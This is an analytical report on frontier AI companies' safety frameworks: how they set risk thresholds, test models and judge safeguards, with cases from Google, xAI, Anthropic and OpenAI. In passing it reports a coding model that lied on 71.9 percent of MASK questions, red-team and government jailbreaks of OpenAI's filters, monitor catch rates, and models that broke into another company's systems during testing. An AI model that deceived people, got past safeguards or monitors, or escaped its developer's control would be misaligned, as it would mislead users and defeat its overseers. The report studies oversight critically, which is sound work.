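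For governance, meaning who decides and who checks them, the combined best practice scored 75 percent and the median company 20 percent. For analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting thresholds, the figures were 39 and 17 percent. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would tolerate. Missing science would produce roughly this pattern, since companies can copy internal audit from banks but have no similar source for a way to measure biological risk from AI. But all twelve have similar incentives, so they might also be vague because it suits them. The scores involve judgment, and they reflect whether a company made a commitment, not how well it was keeping it.

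Anterola and colleagues tried in July 2026 to construct the kind of precise threshold that the companies lack. They wanted a common minimum that outsiders could audit, with each company free to be stricter. For misuse, they start from expected harm. For each type of attack, this is

attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.

The harm that AI adds is calculated as the difference between the harm with AI and the harm without it. This estimate is then adjusted for how the developer releases the model, because a model that anyone can download exposes the world to more risk than one available only to vetted customers.

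In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success causes $10 million in harm, or $200 million in total. With a model's help, they make 1,500 attempts and 3 percent succeed, which raises the total to $450 million, so the model adds $250 million of expected harm a year. If access for vetted customers carries a fifth of the exposure, the added harm is $50 million, and if open weights carry three times the exposure, it is $750 million. With a common threshold of $500 million, the developer would need stronger safeguards only for the open-weight release.

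The method also shows why modest help can matter. An attack often has several stages that must all succeed. With five stages and a 50 percent chance of success at each, about 3 percent of attacks succeed. If help raises the chance at each stage to 60 percent, nearly 8 percent succeed, more than twice as many.

Real numbers are hard to find. Anterola and colleagues chose their own values for illustration, including for the effects of different kinds of release, where the evidence is weakest. They start with $500 billion for the world's annual losses from cybercrime, within a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They concluded that the evidence on biological weapons was too thin to support any number. For automated research, they don't estimate harm but propose measuring AI progress, establishing its normal trend and checking whether a model breaks it. They say this would fit the existing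 wording of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 suggests that auditors would still argue about the trend. Even so, an outsider who thinks an assumed success rate is too low can recalculate with a different one, which isn't possible when a threshold depends on the word "meaningful".

Collman and colleagues think developers should publish numerical risk estimates despite the uncertainty. They reviewed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions from December 2023 to March 2025. None included a process for estimating the probability of catastrophe, before or after safeguards. The frameworks listed foreseeable dangers and, in effect, treated everything else as negligible. NASA, by contrast, often publishes its estimated chances of catastrophic failure and the risk levels at which it would halt. Collman and colleagues suspect developers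 avoid such estimates because honest ones would scare off investors and prompt politicians to ask whether the companies should exist.

Anthropic replies that the science isn't ready. It says in its policy that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and that it wants its recommendations to become more specific over time. Independent work partly supports this. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear threshold, but they conclude that developers should set "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety.

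The reply is a valid objection to demanding exact thresholds, but Collman and colleagues don't demand them. A developer that thinks the risk is between 0.1 and 10 percent can publish that range, and readers would learn a lot from its upper end. Collman and colleagues are less convincing about the companies' motives, which they infer from what the frameworks omit. A developer that sincerely didn't know how to estimate the risk would have omitted the same things.

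### Convenient vagueness and honest ignorance

A developer may leave a threshold vague both because it can't be more precise and because it prefers not to be. Some evidence would help distinguish these reasons.

Ignorance doesn't explain a developer's vagueness about matters it controls. The developer can name the year of a baseline without any new science. Before running a trial of whether its model helps novices, it can also announce how large an effect would count as "significant". If it refuses, it can't blame the difficulty of measurement, because the trial will produce a measurement.

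A threshold can also be defined more precisely than it can be tested. Karnofsky's 2024 definition specifies a budget, a time limit and a minimum chance of success. Nobody can directly measure whether a model meets it, and a precise number could give a false impression of rigour. But two evaluators who disagreed about a model would at least be trying to answer the same question. Karnofsky has since worked on Anthropic's framework, which still uses "significantly help", so the company can't easily say that nobody had thought of a better definition.

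Vagueness in a threshold costs a developer money if it must treat a model as past it whenever the evidence is unclear, but saves the developer money if it need act only once it is convinced. Anthropic's research threshold is cautious in one respect, because automation need only be a "plausible" cause of the doubling. A series of revisions that all made thresholds harder to reach would suggest self-interest, as would internal documents with a more precise definition than the published one.

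By these standards, Anthropic's research threshold looks mostly like an honest attempt at something difficult. It includes a number, a worked example and a stated period for comparison, and METR couldn't determine whether it had been reached even with internal data. The threshold for existing biological weapons is harder to excuse, because Anthropic could define "significantly", and state the baseline for comparison, without knowing whether any model has reached the threshold.

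## How the developer decides whether a model has crossed the threshold

After setting a threshold, the developer has to decide whether each new model has reached it. It chooses when to test, which tests to run, how hard to try to draw out the model's capabilities and how to interpret the scores, and then someone approves the conclusion. A developer that wants to release a model without delay has an interest in each of these choices.

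### Deciding that a model needs testing

Developers update their models often, and fully assessing every small change would waste effort. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body of AI developers, describes how companies decide in advance what performance increase or how much elapsed time will trigger fuller testing. It also notes that developers may prefer to test too many models, because missing a dangerous capability is worse than running an unnecessary test. But developers also have a commercial reason to test less, since a full assessment takes up staff time and can delay a launch. A developer can avoid a full assessment by treating a release as a new version of a model it has already assessed.

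Google faced this accusation in February 2026, when it updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer before answering. The updated version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) called for a further risk assessment when a new version had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

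The Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies' safety commitments, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. Gallagher reports for the group that a spokesperson said Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentary on Google's next model, Google corrected its initial statement but still maintained that its framework required nothing further, and promised to share the additional testing soon.

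Google's documents support most of Gallagher's account. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) covers subjects such as mathematics, coding, physics and chemistry, but reports no tests for the dangers in the framework. However, Gallagher omits that Google need not repeat the steps of an assessment "where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate", so it could have argued that solving puzzles had little to do with weapons or cyberattacks. That argument would have been stronger if Google had published its rationale. The framework lists reasoning among the areas Google tests to detect a material increase, and more than doubling a reasoning score looks like such an increase.

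A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card (a document describing a model and its test results). Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on this model. ConductAtlas's copy of the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* shows that Gemini 3.1 Pro, like its predecessor, had triggered Google's early warning for cyberattacks but had not reached the threshold. If Gallagher is right, this result offers some reassurance that the Deep Think update was safe, though extra time to reason could make a model more capable. But the public had no safety results for the update when Google released it.

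Publishing results can also bring a company more criticism than staying silent. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, quoted in the same commentary, complained of "really bad incentives" if companies that disclose risks face scrutiny while those that do nothing avoid it.

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), a material increase in performance now leads to a full assessment only if Google also believes that the increase could undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. The earlier version gave this possibility as the reason for reassessing a model, not as a separate condition. The change could spare Google from testing for bioweapons risks every time a model gets better at translation. But a doubled score is no longer enough for an outsider to show that Google's rules required a new assessment.

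### Choosing the tests

The cheapest approach the Frontier Model Forum describes is to compare the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model the developer already considers safe. Developers can also test for a specific skill that experts think limits attackers, such as practical laboratory technique. The most realistic option is to simulate much of an attack, with some participants using the model and others working without it. The forum acknowledges that developers often don't check well enough whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to.

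When a model does well on an easy test of a dangerous capability, only a harder, more expensive test could still suggest that the model is below the threshold. Running the harder test may be good science, but a developer with no interest in safety would also have a reason to pay for it. Outsiders could look at whether the developer also orders harder tests when a model does poorly on the easy ones.

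Developers can change a test as well as choose it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports honesty results on "a modified version" of the public dataset MASK. The framework xAI (2025) published in December set a limit for the original version. The modification may fix real faults, but a score on the modified version doesn't show whether the model would have stayed within the limit on the original.

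### Drawing out the model's full ability

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model may score low because it refused. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends testing a version with weaker refusals, sometimes with extra training in the dangerous skill. Testers should put in about as much effort as a realistic attacker would, which means guessing how much that is. They should also leave a margin, because users often find better ways to prompt a model in the months after its release.

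The number of attempts alone can change the result. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task 10 percent of the time. If its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65 percent.

A tester could accurately report either figure, and a developer hoping for a low score would prefer the lower one. The higher figure is more relevant if the attacker can tell which attempt worked. A hacker usually can, but someone trying to follow biological instructions may not know which of ten answers is correct until an experiment fails.

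Even a company that took testing seriously has done insufficient elicitation. In October 2024, after the first year of its policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed on its policy updates page that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers and prompting the model to reason step by step. It judged the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models to be low. It had also finished its latest evaluations three days late, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. In one domain it hadn't designed its tests to provide the safety margin the policy called for, because it didn't know how to predict one with confidence. Outsiders would have struggled to discover any of this if Anthropic hadn't reported it. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, but it also judged how much its own failures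 mattered.

### Reading the results

Test results often conflict. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports how a coding model, with its safeguards removed, performed on two biology tests. It scored 19.9 percent on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, well below human experts' 38.4 percent, but 28.7 percent on troubleshooting virology experiments, above the experts' 22.1 percent. xAI concluded that the model did not meaningfully change the risk because it was weaker than Grok 4, which the company had already released. The Frontier Model Forum mentions expert performance as another possible standard, and the virology score would have been a warning under that standard.

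A developer may also respond to an alert by raising the threshold that triggered it. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its main capability thresholds to give itself time to act. Its 2026 framework allows it to raise an alert threshold that a model has reached if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the main threshold is still distant. This is reasonable, because an alert that every new model triggers is useless. But the team that decides whether an alert was false may also want it to be false.

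A developer that can choose among several honest analyses can still report a misleading result. Suppose a model is dangerous and there are four defensible ways to analyze the test data, which might differ in whether they count partial successes or which participants they exclude. Each analysis has a 30 percent chance of wrongly showing that the model is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four correctly show danger is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. In the other 76 percent of cases, at least one analysis wrongly shows that the model is safe, and the developer can report that one.

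The company could commit to a different rule in advance. The table assumes that each analysis also has a 30 percent chance of finding a safe model dangerous.

| Rule for calling the model safe | Dangerous model passes | Safe model fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one of the four analyses is reassuring | 76% | 1% |
| One analysis, chosen in advance, is reassuring | 30% | 30% |
| At least three of the four are reassuring | 8% | 35% |
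| All four are reassuring | 1% | 76% |

Requiring all four to agree would stop almost every dangerous model but also most safe ones, which developers can fairly object to. Requiring only three to agree would let through far fewer dangerous models than relying on one, and would stop only slightly more safe ones.

In practice, analyses of the same data tend to share mistakes. If all four analyses were always wrong together, choosing among them would make no difference and the error rate would stay at 30 percent. The true rate therefore lies between 30 and 76 percent. A company can end up near the top of that range without cheating. This happens when its analysts recheck every alarming result and stop once they get a reassuring one, without noticing the effect. METR's widely varying estimates of Anthropic's research speed-up show how much results can depend on the choice of method.

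### A limit of 50 percent and a score of 71.9

xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 even though the model exceeded a numerical limit the company had set. Its risk management framework, published on 20 August 2025, treated dishonesty as a warning sign that people might lose control of a model. To be acceptable for deployment, a model had to lie on fewer than half the questions in the MASK benchmark (xAI, 2025). The model card for Grok Code Fast 1, dated six days later, gave a rate of 71.9 percent.

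MASK tests whether a model lies by comparing its answers to the same question, posed once neutrally and once under pressure to answer falsely. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model has lied if its answer contradicts the one it gave to the neutral question.

Gallagher writes that xAI justified the release by saying the limit didn't apply to a coding model. But in the card, xAI didn't mention the limit. It argued that the result did "not currently pose serious concerns" because the model was meant for coding and xAI didn't expect wide use as a general assistant. It also suggested that the high rate came partly from safety training that taught the model to answer any request without clear criminal intent. Elsewhere in the card, xAI acknowledged that people could use the model for general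 chat.

The framework has no exemption for coding models. It does include a clause, which Gallagher doesn't mention, saying that the benefits of some types of release may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark. The example given is releasing a model with hacking skills to trusted defenders. xAI might have used this clause to defend the release, but it didn't cite the clause or weigh benefits against risks in the card. Gallagher's conclusion that xAI ignored its own rule is therefore fair, though Gallagher's summary of xAI's defence is inexact.

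It is less clear whether the release was dangerous. Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch and reported the breach in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), thinks MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk. It measures whether a model will lie when its instructions pressure it to, and a model secretly pursuing its own goals could behave perfectly on such a test. The limit was also lenient, since evasive answers don't count as lies. Grok 2, for example, lied 63 percent of the time but answered honestly only 14 percent of the time. But Gallagher points out that control may matter more for a coding agent, which can act on a computer, than for a chatbot.

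The numerical limit didn't stop xAI, but outsiders could see the breach by comparing two public documents. With Deep Think, they could only argue about the meaning of "material". Gallagher reports that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate but must mean a dishonesty rate, since the article compares it with the limit. The framework that xAI (2026) adopted in June 2026 no longer sets a numerical limit for loss of control, and it describes the final decision on whether a model has reached a threshold as partly "an overall judgment" of the evidence.

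### Claude Opus 4 and the grey zone

Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution in May 2025. Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, uses this example to describe a "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer make a good case that the risk is low, but can't make a broadly convincing case that it is high either. He thinks this zone may be vast and expects Anthropic to stay in it for a long time.

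A developer may be unable to show either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous, partly because the two conclusions need different evidence. Easy quizzes are informative mainly when a model fails them, which suggests that it lacks the dangerous capability. Models can start passing these quizzes years before anyone has a test that could show they are dangerous.

Anthropic tried to narrow the gap with a well-funded randomised controlled trial. Such a trial can measure how much a particular model helps particular people with the tasks the researchers set. If the trial was large enough and novices with the model did no better than those without it, Anthropic would have good evidence that the model gave little help with those tasks.

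Small trials often don't show whether a model has crossed the threshold. In a hypothetical trial, 5 of 50 novices complete a laboratory task without the model and 10 of 50 complete it with the model. The success rate doubles from 10 to 20 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the increase runs from about −4 to +24 percentage points. The result is therefore compatible with the model giving no help and with it more than tripling the success rate. A developer could truthfully report that it found no statistically significant effect, even though the trial hadn't ruled out a large one.

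A bigger trial would narrow that range, but it still couldn't test whether participants could make and release a real weapon. It also wouldn't show what a determined group could do with a year to practise, or what the next model could do. By the time the results arrive, the developer may have replaced the model it tested. Anthropic hadn't yet published its own trial's results when Karnofsky reported that the evidence of high risk was still not compelling.

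A model in the grey zone counts as having crossed the threshold if the developer must show that it is safe, but not if somebody must show that it is dangerous. Anthropic applied the first rule to Claude Opus 4 and accepted the burden that came with it. Karnofsky doubts that companies or governments would do the same if it meant a long pause. He now thinks the original idea of safety frameworks wrongly assumed that there was a single threshold early enough to prevent serious risk, but late enough for evidence of danger to win support for global action.

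### Judging automated research from the inside

Anthropic faced similar doubt in February 2026 about whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. This time it determined that the model had not, but acknowledged that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

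Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks of the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. The company had already promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 alongside the determination. This reduced the harm if the determination was wrong, but it also meant that Anthropic could do much of the required work without declaring the threshold crossed. Two weeks after the determination, Anthropic replaced the policy, and in November it declared that the new policy's threshold for automated research had been met.

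These determinations depend heavily on evidence from inside the company. Google reasonably argues that a developer's actual progress in speeding up its own research is informative, because nobody is likely to work harder at this than a frontier developer. With weapons, outsiders may work harder than the developer to draw out a model's ability, so the developer's tests can underestimate the danger.

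Some of that evidence comes from employees' opinions. METR drew partly on staff surveys in its assessment of Anthropic, and xAI listed employee surveys among the information it might publish. Researchers who use a model every day notice failures that a benchmark misses. But they may also own shares, know which answer would create work for their colleagues, or enjoy believing that their team is ahead. The bias could run in either direction, since a company may want to tell investors that its research is accelerating and regulators that it is under control. An anonymous survey, with the questions and the rule for interpreting the answers fixed in advance, would remove some of these pressures. Asking only the staff who gave inconvenient answers to explain them would add pressure.

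Whoever signs off on a determination relies on all the earlier choices, often as summarized shortly before a planned launch. An executive who sees only the final score can't tell how many analyses the team tried. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it, and making clear who is accountable for the decision. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that the leading developers' frameworks sometimes still didn't make clear who had the authority to decide.

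## How the developer judges its own safeguards adequate

A developer that declares a threshold crossed can still release the model, and to do so it needs only the safeguards that it decides are sufficient. A company in a hurry can therefore admit that a model may be dangerous, take credit for its honesty, and still launch on schedule.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the internal Safety Advisory Group reads a report on the safeguards and can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient. The group tries to keep its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave this decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. Such judgments can slow a company down. In 2026,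 around the time of its Astra model, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards.

### A standard, an argument or a weighing

Developers judge their safeguards in roughly three ways. One is to use a fixed standard, which sets out in advance what the safeguards must achieve. Anthropic's 2025 security standard listed the attackers its safeguards had to withstand, including criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies. Anthropic also estimated that 5 to 10 percent of employees would need to work on security or closely related tasks. An auditor with access to the company could check much of this.

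The matching standard for misuse was looser. Red-teamers had to show that attackers were "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently, but Anthropic set no number of hours and no pass mark. It reasoned that a sensible pass mark would depend on other factors, such as how quickly it could fix a breach. Help also counted only if it greatly exceeded what "other available tools" offered, so a leak that failed the standard one year could pass the next if rivals' models had improved.

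A developer can instead write a safety argument explaining why its chosen safeguards keep the risk low. Anthropic now prefers this for future capabilities because it found lists of required controls "overly rigid". That is a fair complaint, since nobody can list the right defences against attacks that don't exist yet. But the developer then both writes the argument and decides whether it is convincing. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may disagree widely about what makes a good argument, and thinks third parties should eventually decide.

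In a risk-benefit determination, the developer accepts that some risk remains and asks whether the benefits justify it. This is the most permissive of the three, because the developer can accept even a high risk if the benefits are large enough. Governments make similar trade-offs when they approve medicines, but the manufacturer doesn't make the final decision. Anthropic's risk reports must now include a risk-benefit determination. When Anthropic relies on comparisons with rivals, the benefits it considers include its own ability to contribute to safety research and policy, so staying at the frontier can count in favour of the release.

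Companies also mix these approaches. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that it uses to meet legal requirements, allows a release if the remaining risk is "within acceptable levels". OpenAI must record why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that conclusion. If it published that list of changes, outsiders could watch for them.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

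In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the designation as precautionary. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, which covered professional-level puzzles, flaws in web applications and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI considered passing these tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so it couldn't rule the rating out.

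The rating called for safeguards against misuse. Using earlier models, red-teamers spent 1,375 hours trying to defeat OpenAI's filter. They found six "universal jailbreaks", techniques that work across many forbidden requests, and 14 more that worked partially. OpenAI decided that these were "not blocking" and said it would fix them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took about 10 hours to build a jailbreak that succeeded on about 78 percent of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 tries at each.

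OpenAI nevertheless found the risk "sufficiently minimized", partly because it expected new jailbreaks to be hard to discover and partly because it could detect and ban people who used them. If every try had the same chance of success, a 78 percent chance of succeeding within 200 tries would mean less than 1 percent per try. An attacker would then have to risk detection many times, which strengthens the second reason. But this defence depends on how well the monitoring works. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitor caught 78 percent of dangerous prompts and 89 percent of dangerous responses, and most of its alerts were false. OpenAI's framework calls for the company to set a minimum effectiveness for each safeguard, but lets it choose the level.

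The public dispute was about a different requirement, for safeguards against misalignment. These guard against the model sabotaging research, copying itself elsewhere or otherwise acting against its developer. The framework's table lists risks in one column and the safeguards they require in another. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column lists protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The risk column, however, describes a model escaping OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

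OpenAI was already using GPT-5.3-Codex internally. It monitored that use only after the fact, and acknowledged that this wouldn't be adequate for the formal safeguards report the framework describes. It also wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

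The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore California's SB 53, which requires developers to follow their frameworks. Nolan (2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*) reports that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, says that Zvi Mowshowitz and former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler agreed with Calvin.

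An earlier reading is useful because it was written before anyone had a stake in this model. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Stein-Perlman interpreted the framework to mean that High cyber capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. This supports the critics' reading, though the word "probably" also slightly supports OpenAI's claim of ambiguity.

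OpenAI's interpretation fits the purpose of the table, since it ties the safeguard to the risk in the neighbouring column. But elsewhere in the framework, under long-range autonomy, OpenAI calls for a misalignment safeguards report on any model with High capability in a tracked category, and lists the model's lack of autonomy as one argument the report can make. There would be little reason to include that argument if a model without autonomy needed no report. Under the critics' reading, OpenAI could still have released the model if it had written the report and made a good case that the model lacked autonomy.

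That case would have been hard to make with confidence, because OpenAI said it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. OpenAI therefore applied two burdens of proof to the same model, treating it as highly capable at hacking because it couldn't rule that out, but as lacking autonomy because it hadn't seen evidence of it. The first choice let OpenAI appear cautious, and the second exempted it from a safeguard it didn't have ready.

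Outside tests gave mixed evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy. The security company Irregular reports in its *Model Evaluation* that the model completed none of the company's simulated attacks from start to finish and often lost track of what it was doing across several stages. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI may well have been right about the model's autonomy, but it hadn't shown this well enough to do without the safeguard under the precautionary rule it applied to hacking.

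Nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to settle the question before release, and Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to do so. California's attorney general could sue afterwards, but the office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, which gives drafters a reason to be clear. A developer both drafts and interprets its own safety framework, so it benefits from ambiguity if it can choose the less demanding meaning once the model is ready. OpenAI promised clearer wording in future, and was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

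### Anthropic's security standard in May 2025

A developer can also change the standard before judging itself against it. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the model would have to meet, calling the change "a minor revision, amending a footnote". Previously, the only insiders that the safeguards did not have to protect against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working secretly for a foreign government. The revision extended this exemption to all insiders who are either sophisticated or state-compromised.

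Anthropic defined "sophisticated" by access, not expertise. The term covered anyone who had lasting access to systems that process the model's weights or could request temporary access. The standard did not require protection against these people, who were best placed to steal the weights, though it still required protection against employees without such access.

Anthropic argued that this protection against theft would hardly reduce the risks. For weapons, the company was worried about large numbers of people using an unprotected model, which it thought more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. It reasoned that only a few employees could steal the weights, so these employees added little to the overall risk. For automated AI research, it was mainly worried about models sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

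Anthropic's argument about weapons has a gap, because the harm depends on how many people end up with the weights, and a single employee could give everyone an unprotected model by posting them online. Anthropic could answer that an employee is very unlikely to do this, which may be true, but that is not the argument it gave.

The timing is also suspicious. Anthropic had published the previous version only six weeks earlier, and its reason for the change would have been just as good then. It didn't say in its changelog whether it could have met the old wording. If it could, the change was a badly timed clarification, but if it couldn't, Anthropic lowered the standard to match the security it had. The policy allowed alternatives, including temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, though these might have inconvenienced researchers or delayed the launch. Outsiders can at least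 compare the two versions, because Anthropic published both.

### Marginal risk

Developers can also justify weaker safeguards by pointing to risks that already exist. In this marginal-risk argument, a developer estimates the risk without its model, counting the models that others offer, and then the risk with its model. It treats the difference as its own contribution and decides whether that is small enough to accept.

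Suppose ten developers each have a model that adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Each reasons that the other nine already account for nine points, so releasing its own model raises the total only from nine to ten. One point looks small beside the nine that will exist anyway. All ten developers make this argument and release their models, and together they create the entire ten-point risk. None of them has made a mistake in the arithmetic. (Adding the points is a slight simplification. If the ten risks were independent, the total would be 9.6.)

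Here a regulator could discover the problem by adding up the ten estimates. That wouldn't work if the models were substitutes, for example if an attacker needed only one capable model and the chance of a catastrophe was 10% whether one or ten were available.

| | Each model adds separate risk | Any one model is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All ten developers release | 10 points | 10 points |
| One holds back | 9 points | 10 points |
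| Marginal risk of each release | 1 point | 0 points |
| All ten hold back | 0 points | 0 points |

In the right-hand column, every developer can truthfully report that its release adds no risk. The ten contributions sum to zero, even though the developers together cause a ten-point risk.

The same column also illustrates the best argument for marginal-risk reasoning. If nine rivals will release anyway, a developer that holds back loses revenue and protects nobody. Anthropic goes further and argues that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In the left-hand column, suppose that one developer's research lowers the risk from the other nine by two points. If that developer withdrew, the total would rise from 10 points to 11.

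This could be true of a particular company, but both points are the company's own estimate of its usefulness, and every developer would like to believe that it is the careful one. The argument also depends on rivals carrying on regardless. A developer that publicly held back might persuade some of them to follow or prompt a government to act, but a company that expects neither has little reason to test this. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

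Both Anthropic and OpenAI restrict arguments based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other developers' models already pose. Anthropic must describe how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation, and its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a decision that rests heavily on marginal risk. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than that rival.

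OpenAI's conditions would rule out some abuses, but one careless company could still lead the others to weaken their safeguards. If ten developers each blocked 95 percent of dangerous requests and one dropped to 50 percent, attackers would move to that developer's model. A second developer could then drop to 51 percent without adding much risk and still be more protective than the first. The remaining eight could do the same. If the careless developer later repaired its safeguards, the other nine models would stay weakly protected until their developers did so too.

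OpenAI can also take rivals into account less conspicuously, when its Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" in ordinary judgments about whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't attach the three conditions to those judgments.

OpenAI therefore uses two baselines, the tools of 2021 for its biological threshold and rivals' current models for its safeguards. A model might cross the threshold while adding almost nothing to what a rival's model already provides. OpenAI could correctly report both findings, and the second would weaken its response to the first.

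*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that in established risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage and later judges the results against them. The paper finds that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often depart from established frameworks and may undermine them. It is hard to fix criteria in advance if the baseline rises with every rival's release. The paper also doesn't count accepting a risk as mitigating it, because acceptance doesn't reduce the harm.

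A developer could base its decisions on marginal risk, meaning the risk its models add to that from other developers' models, and still report the absolute risk so that readers see both. Anthropic has committed to acknowledging when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if their marginal risk is relatively small.

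## OpenAI's Astra: a threshold declared crossed, August to September 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the top level of its framework for the first time, to its next flagship model, Astra. In less than four weeks, OpenAI announced that Astra might have crossed the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, described a partial pause in its work, confirmed the crossing, approved its own safeguards and released the model.

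### The first warning

OpenAI applied the April 2025 version of its framework. Under that version, a model reaches Critical cyber capability if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as before release, partly because it might be able to break into OpenAI's own systems. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

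On the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It also promised to test the model with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, OpenAI may have been the first frontier developer to commit to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber risks. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release.

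OpenAI had already paused some of its work because other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing in July.

### What stopped and what carried on

OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Much of it concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The table combines these details with OpenAI's 1 September update.

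| Work | What happened to it |
| --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Stopped for two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold until 28 August |
| Astra work that didn't meet the new security rules | Stopped until it did |
| Astra training and tests that met the rules | Continued |
| Smaller-scale training and tests | Continued, though some experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September |

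Research in other areas and work on products also continued, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

It isn't clear how much of the two-week pause was due to the threshold. On 18 August OpenAI gave both the July incident and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down. On 1 September it wrote that the pause followed the incident and was meant to harden its training systems. It gave no start date, so some or all of the two weeks may have come before anyone suspected that Astra was Critical. The hold on the largest run is better evidence that the threshold mattered, because it lasted for three weeks after the first warning and concerned future versions of Astra.

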